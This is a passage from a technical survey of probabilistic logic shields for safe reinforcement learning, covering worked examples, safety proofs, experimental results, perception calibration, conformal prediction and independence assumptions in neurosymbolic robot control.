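$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)}{P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s)}, \qquad P_\pi(\text{safe} \mid s) = \sum_{a} P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded probability |
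|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.140 | 0.236 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.169 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | 0.155 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.270 |

The products add up to 0.592, the probability that the original policy is safe. The same calculation with the shielded probabilities gives 0.763, so the computed crash risk falls from 41 to 24 percent. Turning right becomes more likely despite its crash risk, because its 0.80 probability of being safe is higher than the original policy's average of 0.592.

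The formula is Bayes' rule. If we drew an action from the policy many times, simulated each outcome and discarded every run that ended in a crash, the actions in the remaining runs would follow the shielded policy. Accelerating sometimes ends safely, so the shielded policy still includes it, and it accounts for more than 70 percent of the remaining crash risk.

Under the closed-world assumption, doing nothing counts as perfectly safe only because no rule mentions it. If the car is already rolling towards the obstacle, doing nothing may be as bad as accelerating.

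The shield also has little effect when the policy gives a dangerous action a very high probability. Suppose the policy accelerates with probability 0.99 and brakes with probability 0.01. Multiplying each by the probability that the action is safe gives 0.277 and 0.010. After normalization, the shielded car still accelerates with probability 0.965, and the computed safety rises only from 0.287 to 0.305. A conventional shield that classed accelerating as unsafe would make the car brake every time.

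### What the safety proof covers

Yang and colleagues prove that the shielded policy is never less safe than the original, according to the safety model. Write $X$ for the safety of an action drawn from the original policy. The average of $X$ is the policy's safety, $P_\pi(\text{safe})$. Substituting the shielded probabilities into the same sum gives

$$P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe}) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}{\mathbb{E}[X]} \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[X]^2}{\mathbb{E}[X]} = P_\pi(\text{safe})$$

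The average of $X^2$ is never smaller than the square of the average of $X$. The difference between them is the variance of $X$, so the improvement equals the variance divided by the average. In the driving example this is 0.101 / 0.592 = 0.171, which accounts for the rise from 0.592 to 0.763.

The improvement is zero when all the actions the policy might take are equally safe. If each has a 90 percent chance of a crash, the shield changes nothing and the car probably crashes. If every action is certain to be unsafe, the formula divides by zero, and the software needs a fallback such as an emergency stop.

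The proof concerns risk as calculated from the program's probabilities, so it holds even if those probabilities are wrong. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead and nothing on either side, but the network gives a probability of 0 for an obstacle in front and still gives 0.2 and 0.5 for the sides. The shield then treats turning as risky and accelerating as safe, and raises the probability of accelerating from 0.5 to 0.525. If accelerating into an obstacle causes a crash 90 percent of the time, the real crash risk rises from 45 to 47 percent.

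Correct probabilities wouldn't be enough either, because the guarantee applies to one decision at a time. Small risks can add up over many decisions, as they do along a drone's route. Heck and colleagues point out the same weakness in earlier probabilistic shields that compare the risk of actions separately in each state.

To limit the risk of a whole journey, a shield needs some knowledge of how the environment changes. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate transition probabilities from samples and guarantee, with high confidence, that a safety requirement holds with a chosen probability even in the worst case consistent with the data. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities and recompute the shield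 while the agent explores. This raises the question of how much risk to accept before the estimates are good.

### Training through the shield

Yang and colleagues use policy-gradient learning, which makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected and less likely if they led to less. With a conventional shield, the agent explores with the shielded policy, but the update treats its actions as if the unshielded network had chosen them. Training can then settle on a poor policy even when the shield has perfect information.

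The probabilistic logic shield is a differentiable circuit, so training can update the network through it, as DeepProbLog does. This removes the mismatch but not the incentive to take risks. If accelerating pays well and sometimes gets through the shield, the update makes it more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety loss:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\log P_{\pi^+}(\text{safe} \mid s)$$

A completely safe policy has a loss of 0, and the shielded car has a loss of 0.27. A coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much this loss counts relative to reward. The complete method is called Probabilistic Logic Policy Gradient (PLPG). Training is meant to increase the combined objective, but the printed formula for its gradient gives the safety term the wrong sign, so implementing it literally would train the agent to be less safe.

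The agent doesn't have to crash to learn from this loss, because the program computes the safety of every action, including those the agent didn't take. A policy network usually produces a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. In the driving example, one training step on the safety loss alone changes the score for accelerating by −0.150, braking and doing nothing by +0.052 each, turning left by +0.032 and turning right by +0.013, all multiplied by the learning rate and $\alpha$.

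Yang and colleagues also show that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if it has perfect safety information in every state. Each action then has a safety of 0 or 1, the shield removes every unsafe action, and the safety loss is always 0. This reduces PLPG to ordinary policy-gradient learning on the shielded policy, so the existing convergence theorem applies. For neural networks, that theorem generally guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes can't improve.

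These conditions are strict enough that the driving example fails them even with perfect sensors, because accelerating into a known obstacle still has a safety of 0.1. The result also assumes that the rules correctly identify dangerous actions, and it doesn't cover noisy sensors, which are the main reason for making a shield probabilistic.

### Stars, Pacman and Car Racing

Yang and colleagues tested PLPG in three simple games, with two versions of each. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 × 15 grid and has to avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, moving ghosts replace the fires. In Car Racing, the agent drives round a track and has to stay off the grass. Every episode of a game used the same map, according to the published conference version of the paper.

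The experiments compared PLPG with PPO, a standard learning algorithm with no shield. They also compared it with VSRL, which rounds each sensor reading to 0 or 1 before blocking actions, and with ε-VSRL, a new variant that accepts any action with a small probability ε. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, and every experiment was run with five random seeds.

The "noisy" sensors were neural networks that Yang and colleagues trained beforehand to more than 99 percent accuracy, measured on 100 examples. Even a network that made no errors on that test could have a true error rate of about 3 percent. The table gives the total number of safety violations during training, scaled to between 0 and 1 separately for each game.

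| Game | PPO | VSRL, perfect sensors | PLPG, perfect sensors | VSRL, noisy sensors | ε-VSRL, noisy sensors | PLPG, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, reliable moves | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Stars, unreliable moves | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
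| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Yang and colleagues report that, with perfect sensors, PLPG had 50.2 percent fewer violations than PPO and 25.7 percent fewer than VSRL. With noisy sensors, it had 51.3 percent fewer than PPO, 24.5 percent fewer than VSRL and 13.5 percent fewer than ε-VSRL. PLPG earned about as much reward as the others, or slightly more.

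These percentages seem to be differences between scaled scores. With perfect sensors, the averages in the table differ by 44 and 24 points, roughly matching the reported percentages, while the relative reductions are larger, at 57 and 41 percent. Most of the advantage comes from Car Racing. In Pacman with one ghost and noisy sensors, PLPG did no better than ε-VSRL.

Yang and colleagues argue that rounding sensor readings makes an agent less safe. Their results give little support for this, since VSRL had about as many violations with perfect sensors as with noisy sensors whose readings were rounded. PLPG's lead over VSRL is just as large with perfect sensors, so it probably comes mostly from training through the shield. The noisy sensors were also quite accurate, so the test was mild.

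With noisy sensors, training with both the safety loss and the reward signal gave on average 25.5 percent fewer violations than the safety loss alone and 15.5 percent fewer than the reward signal alone. The coefficient $\alpha$ worked best between about 0.1 and 1. At $\alpha = 5$, reward collapsed in every game and violations usually rose. Yang and colleagues chose the $\alpha$ and ε that gave the fewest violations in each game, which probably makes PLPG and ε-VSRL look better compared with methods that had nothing to tune.

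In Car Racing, VSRL with perfect sensors left the track more often than PPO with no shield. Yang and colleagues attribute this to inertia. The sensors detect grass next to the car but not the car's speed, so an action that counts as safe under the rules can still carry it off the track. Their printed rules have other gaps. Accelerating counts as unsafe if there is grass on exactly one side, but no rule uses the program's reading for grass in front. If the track bends and the only grass nearby is straight ahead, accelerating therefore counts as safe.

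A low violation score relative to PPO can still mean many accidents. In Pacman with one ghost, a score of 1 corresponds to 7,000 violations, so the shielded agent's score of 0.65 means about 4,500 collisions during training, even with perfect sensors.

### The cost of looking further ahead

A one-step rule detects a ghost only in the next cell, which may be too late. Yang and colleagues therefore wrote programs that look several steps ahead and tested them in Pacman with one ghost.

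| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Compilation (s) | Evaluation (s) | Scaled reward | Scaled violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 1.70 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 15.94 | 27.39 | – | – |

The second step helped most. The number of sensors grows moderately, because $2N(N+1)$ cells lie within $N$ moves of the agent, but the number of ways a ghost and the agent can meet grows much faster. Compiling the circuit beforehand did not make the control loop fast enough, because evaluating the four-step circuit took longer than compiling it. At 27.39 seconds per decision, 600,000 sequential decisions would take 190 days. A robot that decides ten times a second could barely evaluate the two-step circuit in time.

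The printed two-step program treats every cell that a ghost could reach as occupied, so it needs no probabilities for the ghosts' movements. This is cautious, but it can leave the agent without guidance when a ghost is close. A ghost in the next cell can reach every cell open to the agent within two moves. With perfect sensors, every action then has a safety of 0, and the shielding formula divides by zero.

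### Several agents, each with its own shield

When several robots share a warehouse, what is safe for one depends on what the others do. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent its own shield and policy. They define one set of policies as at least as safe as another if every agent is at least as safe under its own shield. The single-agent proof then applies to each agent, and computation grows only linearly with the number of agents.

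This definition leaves out interactions that no individual shield describes. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Both robots' sensors report an empty doorway, so both shields give entering a safety of 1. The robots then collide inside, even though each policy was as safe as possible according to its own shield. To prevent this, the rules would have to account for the other robot's likely action or give one robot priority.

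Chatterji and Acar also state that shielding makes the group strictly safer whenever some agent's original policy violates its shield. This also requires that the actions the agent might take differ in safety, because the variance formula shows no improvement when they are all equally unsafe.

The experiments tested cooperation more than the prevention of physical harm. In the game Stag-Hunt, two players earn the most if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone does badly. Hunting a hare reliably earns a modest reward. Unshielded agents settled on hunting hares and earned about 2 points per round. A shield that forbade hunting hares raised the reward to 5. On a grid where agents had to move to the stag together, unshielded pairs caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode. A weak shield, which required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, raised this to 12.8, and a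 stronger one raised it to 77.3.

In groups of five, shielding some agents also made the others more cooperative, particularly when they all shared one neural network. In a warehouse, this effect could spread bad behavior as easily as good, since a mistake in one robot's rules would also influence the training of robots without those rules.

### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, by Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), extends the shield's lookahead without building larger circuits. The agent chooses among options, which are manoeuvres made of several actions, such as "drive to the next intersection on the left", and follows the chosen option until it ends. The method learns from experience how safe each option is, then reweights options as the original shield reweights actions.

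The safety of option $o$ from state $s$ is the product of the one-step safeties along the way, averaged over the ways the manoeuvre could go. If $a$ is the next action, $s'$ the state it leads to, and $\beta_o(s')$ the probability that the option ends there, then

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s, o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ P(\text{safe} \mid s, a)\, \big( \beta_o(s') + (1 - \beta_o(s'))\, P(\text{safe} \mid s', o) \big) \Big]$$

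If the option ends at $s'$, its safety is the safety of the current step. Otherwise, the safety of the current step is multiplied by the safety of the rest. Suppose a street is three moves long and the moves have safeties of 1, 0.9 and 0.5. The option has a safety of 0.5 before the last move, 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the second, and 1 × 0.45 = 0.45 before the first. A one-step shield would accept the first move as perfectly safe, but the option shield accounts for the danger of the later moves before the car enters the street.

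Ascari and colleagues prove that this equation has exactly one solution if every option ends within some fixed number of steps $N$. Applying the equation $N$ times to any initial guess gives that solution exactly, because each application makes the values correct one step further back from the end.

Computing an option's safety exactly would require transition probabilities, so a second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate it from observed moves. After each move, the critic's estimate shifts part of the way towards the one-step safety multiplied by its own estimate for the rest of the option. Suppose the estimate for the street is 0.5, the first move has a one-step safety of 1, and the estimate from the next cell is 0.45. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for the street falls to 0.495. The logic program has already computed the one-step safety, so the update requires no additional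 logical inference.

Probabilistic Option Shielding was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. On the Large Map, the agent had to avoid a military zone at all times and pedestrians near a school during school hours. The only baselines that consistently reached the goal were OptionPPO, which chooses among the same options without a shield, and OptionPPO-Lag, which adds an adjustable penalty for violations. When Probabilistic Option Shielding learned its critic during the task, it had 87 percent fewer violations than OptionPPO and 83 percent fewer than OptionPPO-Lag. With a critic trained beforehand, it had almost none.

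The agent with the one-step shield also committed few violations on this map, but it never learned to reach the goal. The smaller Stochastic Map allows a fair comparison because both methods learned good routes there. On that map, the car repeated its previous action with probability 0.3, as if it had inertia. Compared with the one-step shield, option shielding reduced violations by 75 percent when it learned the critic during the task and by 98 percent with a pretrained critic.

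The pretrained results require an earlier phase of data collection, in which the agent or a simulator must visit the dangerous parts of the map. The critic's only inputs are the car's coordinates and whether it is school time, so it effectively learns a map of danger in one city. An engineer could reuse the rule about pedestrians in another city but would have to retrain the critic. Unlike the rules, the critic isn't white-box, but Ascari and colleagues plotted its estimates as heat maps, which makes large mistakes easy to find.

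They assumed correct rules and noise-free sensors. With noisy sensors, multiplying the one-step probabilities could mislead in the same way as multiplying along a drone's route. For instance, it could count one uncertain detection of a parked car as a new risk at every step.

### From grid worlds to physical robots

None of these experiments used a physical robot. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Debot, Venturato and colleagues, applies the original shields to MiniHack, a dungeon game, where the agents again had perfect sensors. People can add lava to a level, or replace the shield, without retraining the agent, which would be useful on a robot. The shield still works on the new lava because its rule covers lava in general and the game supplies its location, whereas a robot using a camera would first have to recognise the lava.

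Another obstacle is that the ProbLog shields handle only discrete actions. Yang and colleagues therefore simplified Car Racing to five actions, with turns always at full steering and braking always at the same force. A real car or robot arm needs intermediate values. In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) consider safety rules over continuous states and actions essential for real robots. Conventional shields have this difficulty too. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes a shield for discrete spaces and leaves the extension to fast-changing continuous environments to future work.

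Training on the robot itself also looks too dangerous, since a shielded agent can collide thousands of times in a simple game. A more realistic plan is to train in simulation, keep the shield on the finished robot, and add a fixed safety limit. If the driving program removed every action with a safety below 0.75 and then reweighted the rest, it would never accelerate in the example, and the computed crash risk would fall from 24 to 9 percent. The program would need a fallback for states where no action reaches 0.75, and the limit wouldn't help if the sensors missed the obstacle.

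## When perception probabilities are miscalibrated or dependent

A shield lets a car accelerate into an obstacle if the network reports an empty road. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a shield's guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. Exact inference does not relax those assumptions. Weighted model counting introduces no error of its own, but wrong inputs still produce a wrong answer. A single input can be wrong because facts to which the network assigns a probability of 0.9 are not true nine times in ten. The answer can also be wrong when every input probability is correct, if the program treats facts that tend to fail together as independent.

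### How overconfidence crosses a threshold

A network is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the images for which it gives "obstacle" a probability of 0.8, 80 percent should contain an obstacle. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. An engineer sorts $N$ test predictions into bins by their stated probability, then compares the average stated probability in each bin $B$ with the share of its predictions that came true:

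$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{N}\, \big|\, \text{share true}(B) - \text{average stated}(B)\, \big|$$

Suppose a program lets a drone land if the probability is above 0.9 that the ground is firm, nobody is below and there are no overhead wires. The network gives each condition a probability of 0.97, so the program computes 0.97³ ≈ 0.913 and the drone lands. If statements that get 0.97 are true only 90 percent of the time, the correct value is 0.9³ ≈ 0.729. An error of 7 points in each fact becomes an error of 18 points in the conclusion.

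A low calibration error can also hide a dangerous condition, because it is an average. Suppose a network gives "person" a probability of 0.02 in each of 10,000 frames, and 200 of them contain a person. Its calibration error on these frames is zero. But suppose 9,000 of the frames were taken in daytime and 20 of those contain a person, while the other 1,000 were taken at dusk and 180 of those contain a person. At dusk the real probability is 0.18, nine times the stated one.

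CPS-VO's *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, the summary of a US research project that runs until 2027, describes a fundamental mismatch between the uncertainty in networks' outputs and the assumptions of the components that use them. The project aims for calibration that withstands temporary sensor faults, is consistent with how the system can move over time, and accounts for the task the outputs will be used for. Its test vehicle is a one-tenth-scale racing car.

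### Recalibration and conformal prediction

The simplest repair is to leave the network alone and correct its output. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, $a$ and $b$, fitted on labelled examples that the network did not see in training:

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln \frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

With $a$ = 0.63 and $b$ = 0, a stated 0.97 becomes 0.90, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. When $a$ is positive, the correction never changes the order of two predictions. If the network assigns a lower probability of a person being present to an image of a person than to an image of an empty road, recalibration keeps them in the wrong order. Platt scaling also does not guarantee that the corrected probabilities are right.

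As *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) describes it, conformal prediction turns a single prediction into a confidence set. Its guarantee applies to that set. In a common version, an engineer takes 99 labelled images and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the 90th smallest score is 0.7, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3 for a new image. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct label is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it is among the lowest 90 with a probability of at least 90 percent. The set therefore contains the correct label at least 90 percent of the time, even if the network is badly calibrated.

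A robot can apply its rules to every label in the set. If a patch of ground gets 0.55 for pavement, 0.35 for gravel and 0.1 for grass, the set is pavement and gravel, and the drone lands only if the rules permit both. Logical knowledge can also shrink the sets by removing impossible combinations of labels, which doesn't reduce coverage as long as the knowledge is correct. Ledaguenel and colleagues study several ways to combine logic with conformal prediction, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) also combines the two.

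The 90 percent guarantee is an average over the conditions in the calibration images, so the sets could be right 98 percent of the time by day and 18 percent at dusk if dusk makes up a tenth of the images. If the robot then works only at dusk, the guarantee no longer applies, and the procedure does not detect the change. Engineers can reweight the calibration images, but only if they know how much more or less common each kind of image has become. Consecutive video frames also weaken the guarantee, because 99 frames from one flight may provide little more information than one. If a rule depends on five labels, each with its own 90 percent set, the guaranteed probability that all five sets are right is only 50 percent.

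### Two detectors and one cause

Even perfectly calibrated detectors can mislead a program that multiplies their probabilities. Suppose a robot has two cameras, each with a detector that misses an object 10 percent of the time. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the object 1 percent of the time. Now suppose there is glare 10 percent of the time, and it raises each miss rate to 55 percent. Without glare, each rate is 5 percent. Each detector still misses 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 10 percent of objects overall, but the joint rate is

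$$0.1 \times 0.55^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0325$$

or 3.25 percent, more than three times as high. A probabilistic logic program can represent this by making glare a shared cause:

```
0.1::glare.
detector(a).
detector(b).
0.55::miss(D) :- detector(D), glare.
0.05::miss(D) :- detector(D), \+ glare.
both_miss :- miss(a), miss(b).
```

The probabilistic choices in this program are still independent. Glare is one of them, and each detector has its own chance of missing in each condition. The misses become dependent because both rules refer to the same `glare` fact.

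The program can also show whether more hardware would help. With a third camera of the same kind, the rate at which all the cameras miss an object would fall to about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.1 percent if their misses were independent. A radar that misses 10 percent of objects regardless of glare would be a better second detector than another camera, because the radar and one camera would both miss only 1 percent of objects. The joint miss rate of 3.25 percent for two cameras is an average over 30 percent in glare and 0.25 percent otherwise, so if the robot can recognise glare, a neural predicate can usefully replace the constant glare probability of 0.1.

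To get the 55 and 5 percent figures, somebody has to test the detectors with and without glare. If the engineer knows only the overall miss rates, the limits used for the points of a drone's route apply here too, and the joint miss rate could be anything from 0, if the detectors never miss the same object, to 10 percent, if they always miss together. A cautious engineer would have to plan for 10. The warehouse robot's 0.36 probability of having to stop also relied on independence. Without that assumption, the same three facts allow any value from 0.2 to 0.6, so the probability may or may not reach the robot's braking threshold of 0.3. For a larger program, linear programming can find the limits by treating the probability of each possible world as an unknown, but the number of unknowns doubles with every added fact.

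### Shared maps and shared positions

ProMis estimates all its map relations from the same shifted maps, but Kohaut and colleagues enter them into the program as separate facts and multiply their probabilities. The software shifts each map feature separately, so the distances to a park and to a road are independent under its error model. But a volunteer may have traced the park and the road from the same misaligned aerial photograph, in which case their errors would be correlated.

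Relations to the same feature are dependent even under the error model. In ProMis, one feature can have several labels, so a hospital may count both as a hospital and as a public building. Suppose the distance to it is 20 m with a standard deviation of 5 m. A rule that requires more than 15 m from hospitals and from public buildings holds with probability 0.841, since both conditions test the same distance. Multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 0.707, which is too cautious. If a rule instead lets a medical drone fly within 25 m of either, the true probability is again 0.841, but assuming independence gives 0.975, which is too high. Checking the complete rule on each shifted map, as for a whole route, would avoid both errors.

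In the simulation with seven drones, the program received 21 distances as separate signals, although Kohaut and colleagues computed them all from seven estimated positions. An error in one drone's position therefore changes six distances. The program also gives some probability to an arrangement that is impossible on a flat map, in which one drone is within 25 m of the other six but those six are all more than 25 m from one another.

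In this case, the error from assuming independence is mostly on the safe side. If each pair has a 0.01 probability of being too close, the probability that at least one pair is too close must lie between 0.01 and 0.21. Assuming independence gives 0.19, close to the worst case. The same assumption is more dangerous for the two cameras, because that hazard requires several failures at once. There it gives a probability of 1 percent, when the worst case is 10 percent. So an engineer who cannot measure every dependence should start with the rules in which one component is supposed to back up another.

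### The argument over independence

Researchers also disagree about what the independence assumption does during training. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a traffic light that can't be red and green at once. A network gives red the probability $r$ and green the probability $g$, and training rewards it for satisfying the rule. With independent outputs, the rule holds with probability $1 - rg$, which reaches 1 only if $r$ or $g$ is 0. Training therefore pushes the network to be certain that one particular light is off, even without evidence in the image. The network can't learn to say that exactly one light is on and that each is equally likely, because $r = g = 0.5$ gives a probability of 0.25 to both being on. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this bias towards certainty holds for logical rules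 in general.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, reply that the bias came from training only on examples that satisfy the rule. They repeated the traffic-light task in DeepProbLog, using images of handwritten zeros for lights that are off and ones for lights that are on. When the training data also included labelled violations, the networks learned to recognise each light almost perfectly. Without the violations, the networks classified both lights as off whatever the images contained. Faronius and Dos Martires also point out that a language like DeepProbLog can build any dependence from independent facts and rules, as the glare program does.

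In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), the original critics reply that the traffic-light task was too easy because its labels allow only one reading of the images. They trained networks on pairs of zeros and ones labelled only as "same" or "different". All 20 runs learned to predict the label, but 11 had swapped the digits. Since both readings fit the labels, a well-calibrated network would give half its probability to each. But if a network that treats the digits as independent gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each image, it also gives "same" and "different" equal probability and fails the task. A network with a single output for all four combinations of digits learned to divide its probability between the two readings, given a suitable training objective.

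The critics accept that extra facts in the program can restore dependence, but note that programs in shared benchmarks rarely contain any. The disagreement is therefore more about practice than mathematics, and Marra and colleagues call independence a modelling choice. A robot builder who trains each detector on labelled images avoids most of the training problem, but van Krieken and colleagues point out that blocked views remain a problem. If a truck hides a cyclist who must be in either the left or the right lane, two independent outputs can't express that there is exactly one cyclist. In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) address this by having a network build its answer over many steps. Each step assumes independence, but the complete answer can contain dependencies. They report strong calibration, including on a benchmark for rule-based driving.

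### Keeping a small set of likely states

A robot that plans several actions ahead needs to know the state of its surroundings as a whole. Common practice is to take the most likely answer for each fact and plan as if all of them were true. Azran and Keren (2026), in *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception*, instead keep a "minimal belief set", the smallest set of states whose probabilities add up to a chosen level $\theta$, such as 0.9. A planner can then look for actions that work in every state in the set.

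For each fact, the software asks a vision-language model a question about an image, such as "Is the top shelf clear?", and compares the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No". It corrects the result by Platt scaling and multiplies the probabilities of the facts as if they were independent. It then removes the states that break the task's constraints and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The planner Fast Downward can often derive these constraints automatically, such as the rule that an object can't be in two places at once.

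Azran and Keren work through an example with three facts, which we can read as milk on the top shelf (0.4), milk on the bottom shelf (0.7) and fridge door open (0.9). The milk must be on exactly one shelf.

| Top | Bottom | Door open | Product | Allowed? | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | 0.378 | yes | 0.700 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.252 | no | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 0.162 | no | 0 |
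| yes | no | yes | 0.108 | yes | 0.200 |
| no | yes | no | 0.042 | yes | 0.078 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.028 | no | 0 |
| no | no | no | 0.018 | no | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 0.012 | yes | 0.022 |

For $\theta$ = 0.8, the minimal set contains the two allowed states with probabilities 0.7 and 0.2. The search finds them without listing all eight states. It starts from the most likely state before constraints are applied and queues every state that differs from it in one fact. It then repeatedly takes the most probable state from the queue, adds it to the set if it is allowed, and queues its neighbours either way. The search stops when the set's total probability reaches $\theta$.

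The search has to pass through forbidden states here because the milk can't move between shelves in a single change, so the second state in the set is reachable only through a less likely state or a forbidden one. The order is correct because every state can be reached from the starting point by changes that never raise the probability, so no state is reachable only through less probable ones. Without constraints, the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of facts times the number of states kept. Constraints can make it exponential in the worst case, though the median search in the tests visited fewer than 160 states.

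### Tests of the belief sets

Azran and Keren ran GPT-4.1 on images from three simulated settings: stacked blocks with realistic lighting (Photorealistic Blocksworld), groceries on tables (Groceries World), and household scenes with objects hidden in closed containers (ALFWorld). Coverage is the share of test images for which the set contained the true state. The table gives the results for $\theta$ = 0.9.

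| Setting | Coverage of the single best guess | Coverage of the belief set | Probability attributed to the set | Average number of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 79% | 93% | 96% | 4.4 |
| Groceries World | 28% | 78% | 91% | 27 |
| ALFWorld | 52% | 86% | 91% | 1,039 |

The sets were much smaller than those of a simpler method that leaves every doubtful fact undecided. In Groceries World, the simpler method's sets needed an average of 1,139 states to reach 70 percent coverage.

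Azran and Keren looked for the largest belief set for which a planner could find a plan that works in every state in the set. In Groceries World, these plans reached the goal in 80.0 percent of tasks, compared with 70.7 percent for plans made from the best guess. In Blocksworld, the figures were 32.6 and 16.7 percent. The 16.7 percent is hard to reconcile with the table. The best guess was the true state in 79 percent of images, and planning from the true state always succeeded in a later run, so planning from the best guess should have succeeded far more often. Perhaps the two experiments used different sets of facts.

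Another test gave the planner one extra observation, like the one a robot would get by opening a cupboard. On 115 ALFWorld tasks with hidden objects, the observation raised the success rate from 93.0 to 96.5 percent for the belief-set planner and from 72.2 to 80.0 percent for the best guess. The observation was free of errors, and none of these tests used a physical robot.

### Why the confidence level does not certify coverage

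In Groceries World, the belief sets had a stated probability of 91 percent but contained the true state only 78 percent of the time. Azran and Keren prove that the search returns a minimal set for the probabilities it receives, but they explain that the set's total probability equals its coverage only if those probabilities are well calibrated for whole states. Platt scaling corrects the probabilities of individual facts, and it used the same correction for all facts in a setting, so the probabilities for some kinds of fact could remain overconfident. The gap was larger for some weaker models. With the small open model Gemma 4 E2B, sets built for $\theta$ = 0.9 in Blocksworld contained the true state in only 44 percent of images, even though the calibration images came from the same simulator.

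Azran and Keren simulated a disturbance, such as bad lighting, that corrupts several facts at once. They gave the search the correct probability of each fact, so that independence was the only false assumption. The average shortfall in the sets' true probability was at most 4.4 points, but in one ALFWorld condition only 27 percent of the sets had a true probability of 0.9 or more. The sets' coverage stayed between 84 and 98 percent, while the best guess's coverage fell as low as 3.8 percent. The sets grew to as much as 4.6 times the necessary size.

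This test is also easier than real glare. Its correct probabilities already account for the disturbance, so those of the affected facts move towards 0.5 and the search keeps more states. Under real glare, a perception model may assign high probability to the wrong value of every affected fact, and the search then keeps only a small set of states.

Azran and Keren leave the calibration of $\theta$ against true coverage to future work. An engineer could use conformal prediction to target 90 percent coverage by recording, for each of 99 labelled scenes, how large $\theta$ must be for the set to include the true state, then using the 90th smallest value. For Groceries World, that value would probably lie between 0.95, which gave 85 percent coverage with 64 states on average, and 0.99, which gave 96 percent with 248. The result would hold only for scenes like the 99, and no value of $\theta$ can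 include a state that the constraints exclude. Groceries World requires every item to be on a table or in the gripper, so if a carton falls on the floor, the true state is missing from every set.

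## When a network learns the wrong meaning for a symbol

A badly calibrated pedestrian detector still responds to pedestrians, but a network that learned its symbols only from a program's final answers may not. Suppose an engineer trains a car's vision network through the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", using images labelled only "stop" or "go". The network can learn to output `red_light` for both red lights and pedestrians, and never output `pedestrian`. The car still stops whenever it should, so nothing in the training data corrects the network.

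*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a formal theory of reasoning shortcuts. The example shows a failure of symbol grounding, which means connecting a symbol to the thing it is supposed to stand for. The failure becomes dangerous when someone reuses the network with different rules. Suppose the engineer installs the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians.

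| In the scene | Network's output | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule, correct symbols | Emergency rule, network's symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | `red_light` | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian | `red_light` | stop | stop | go |
| Both | `red_light` | stop | stop | go |

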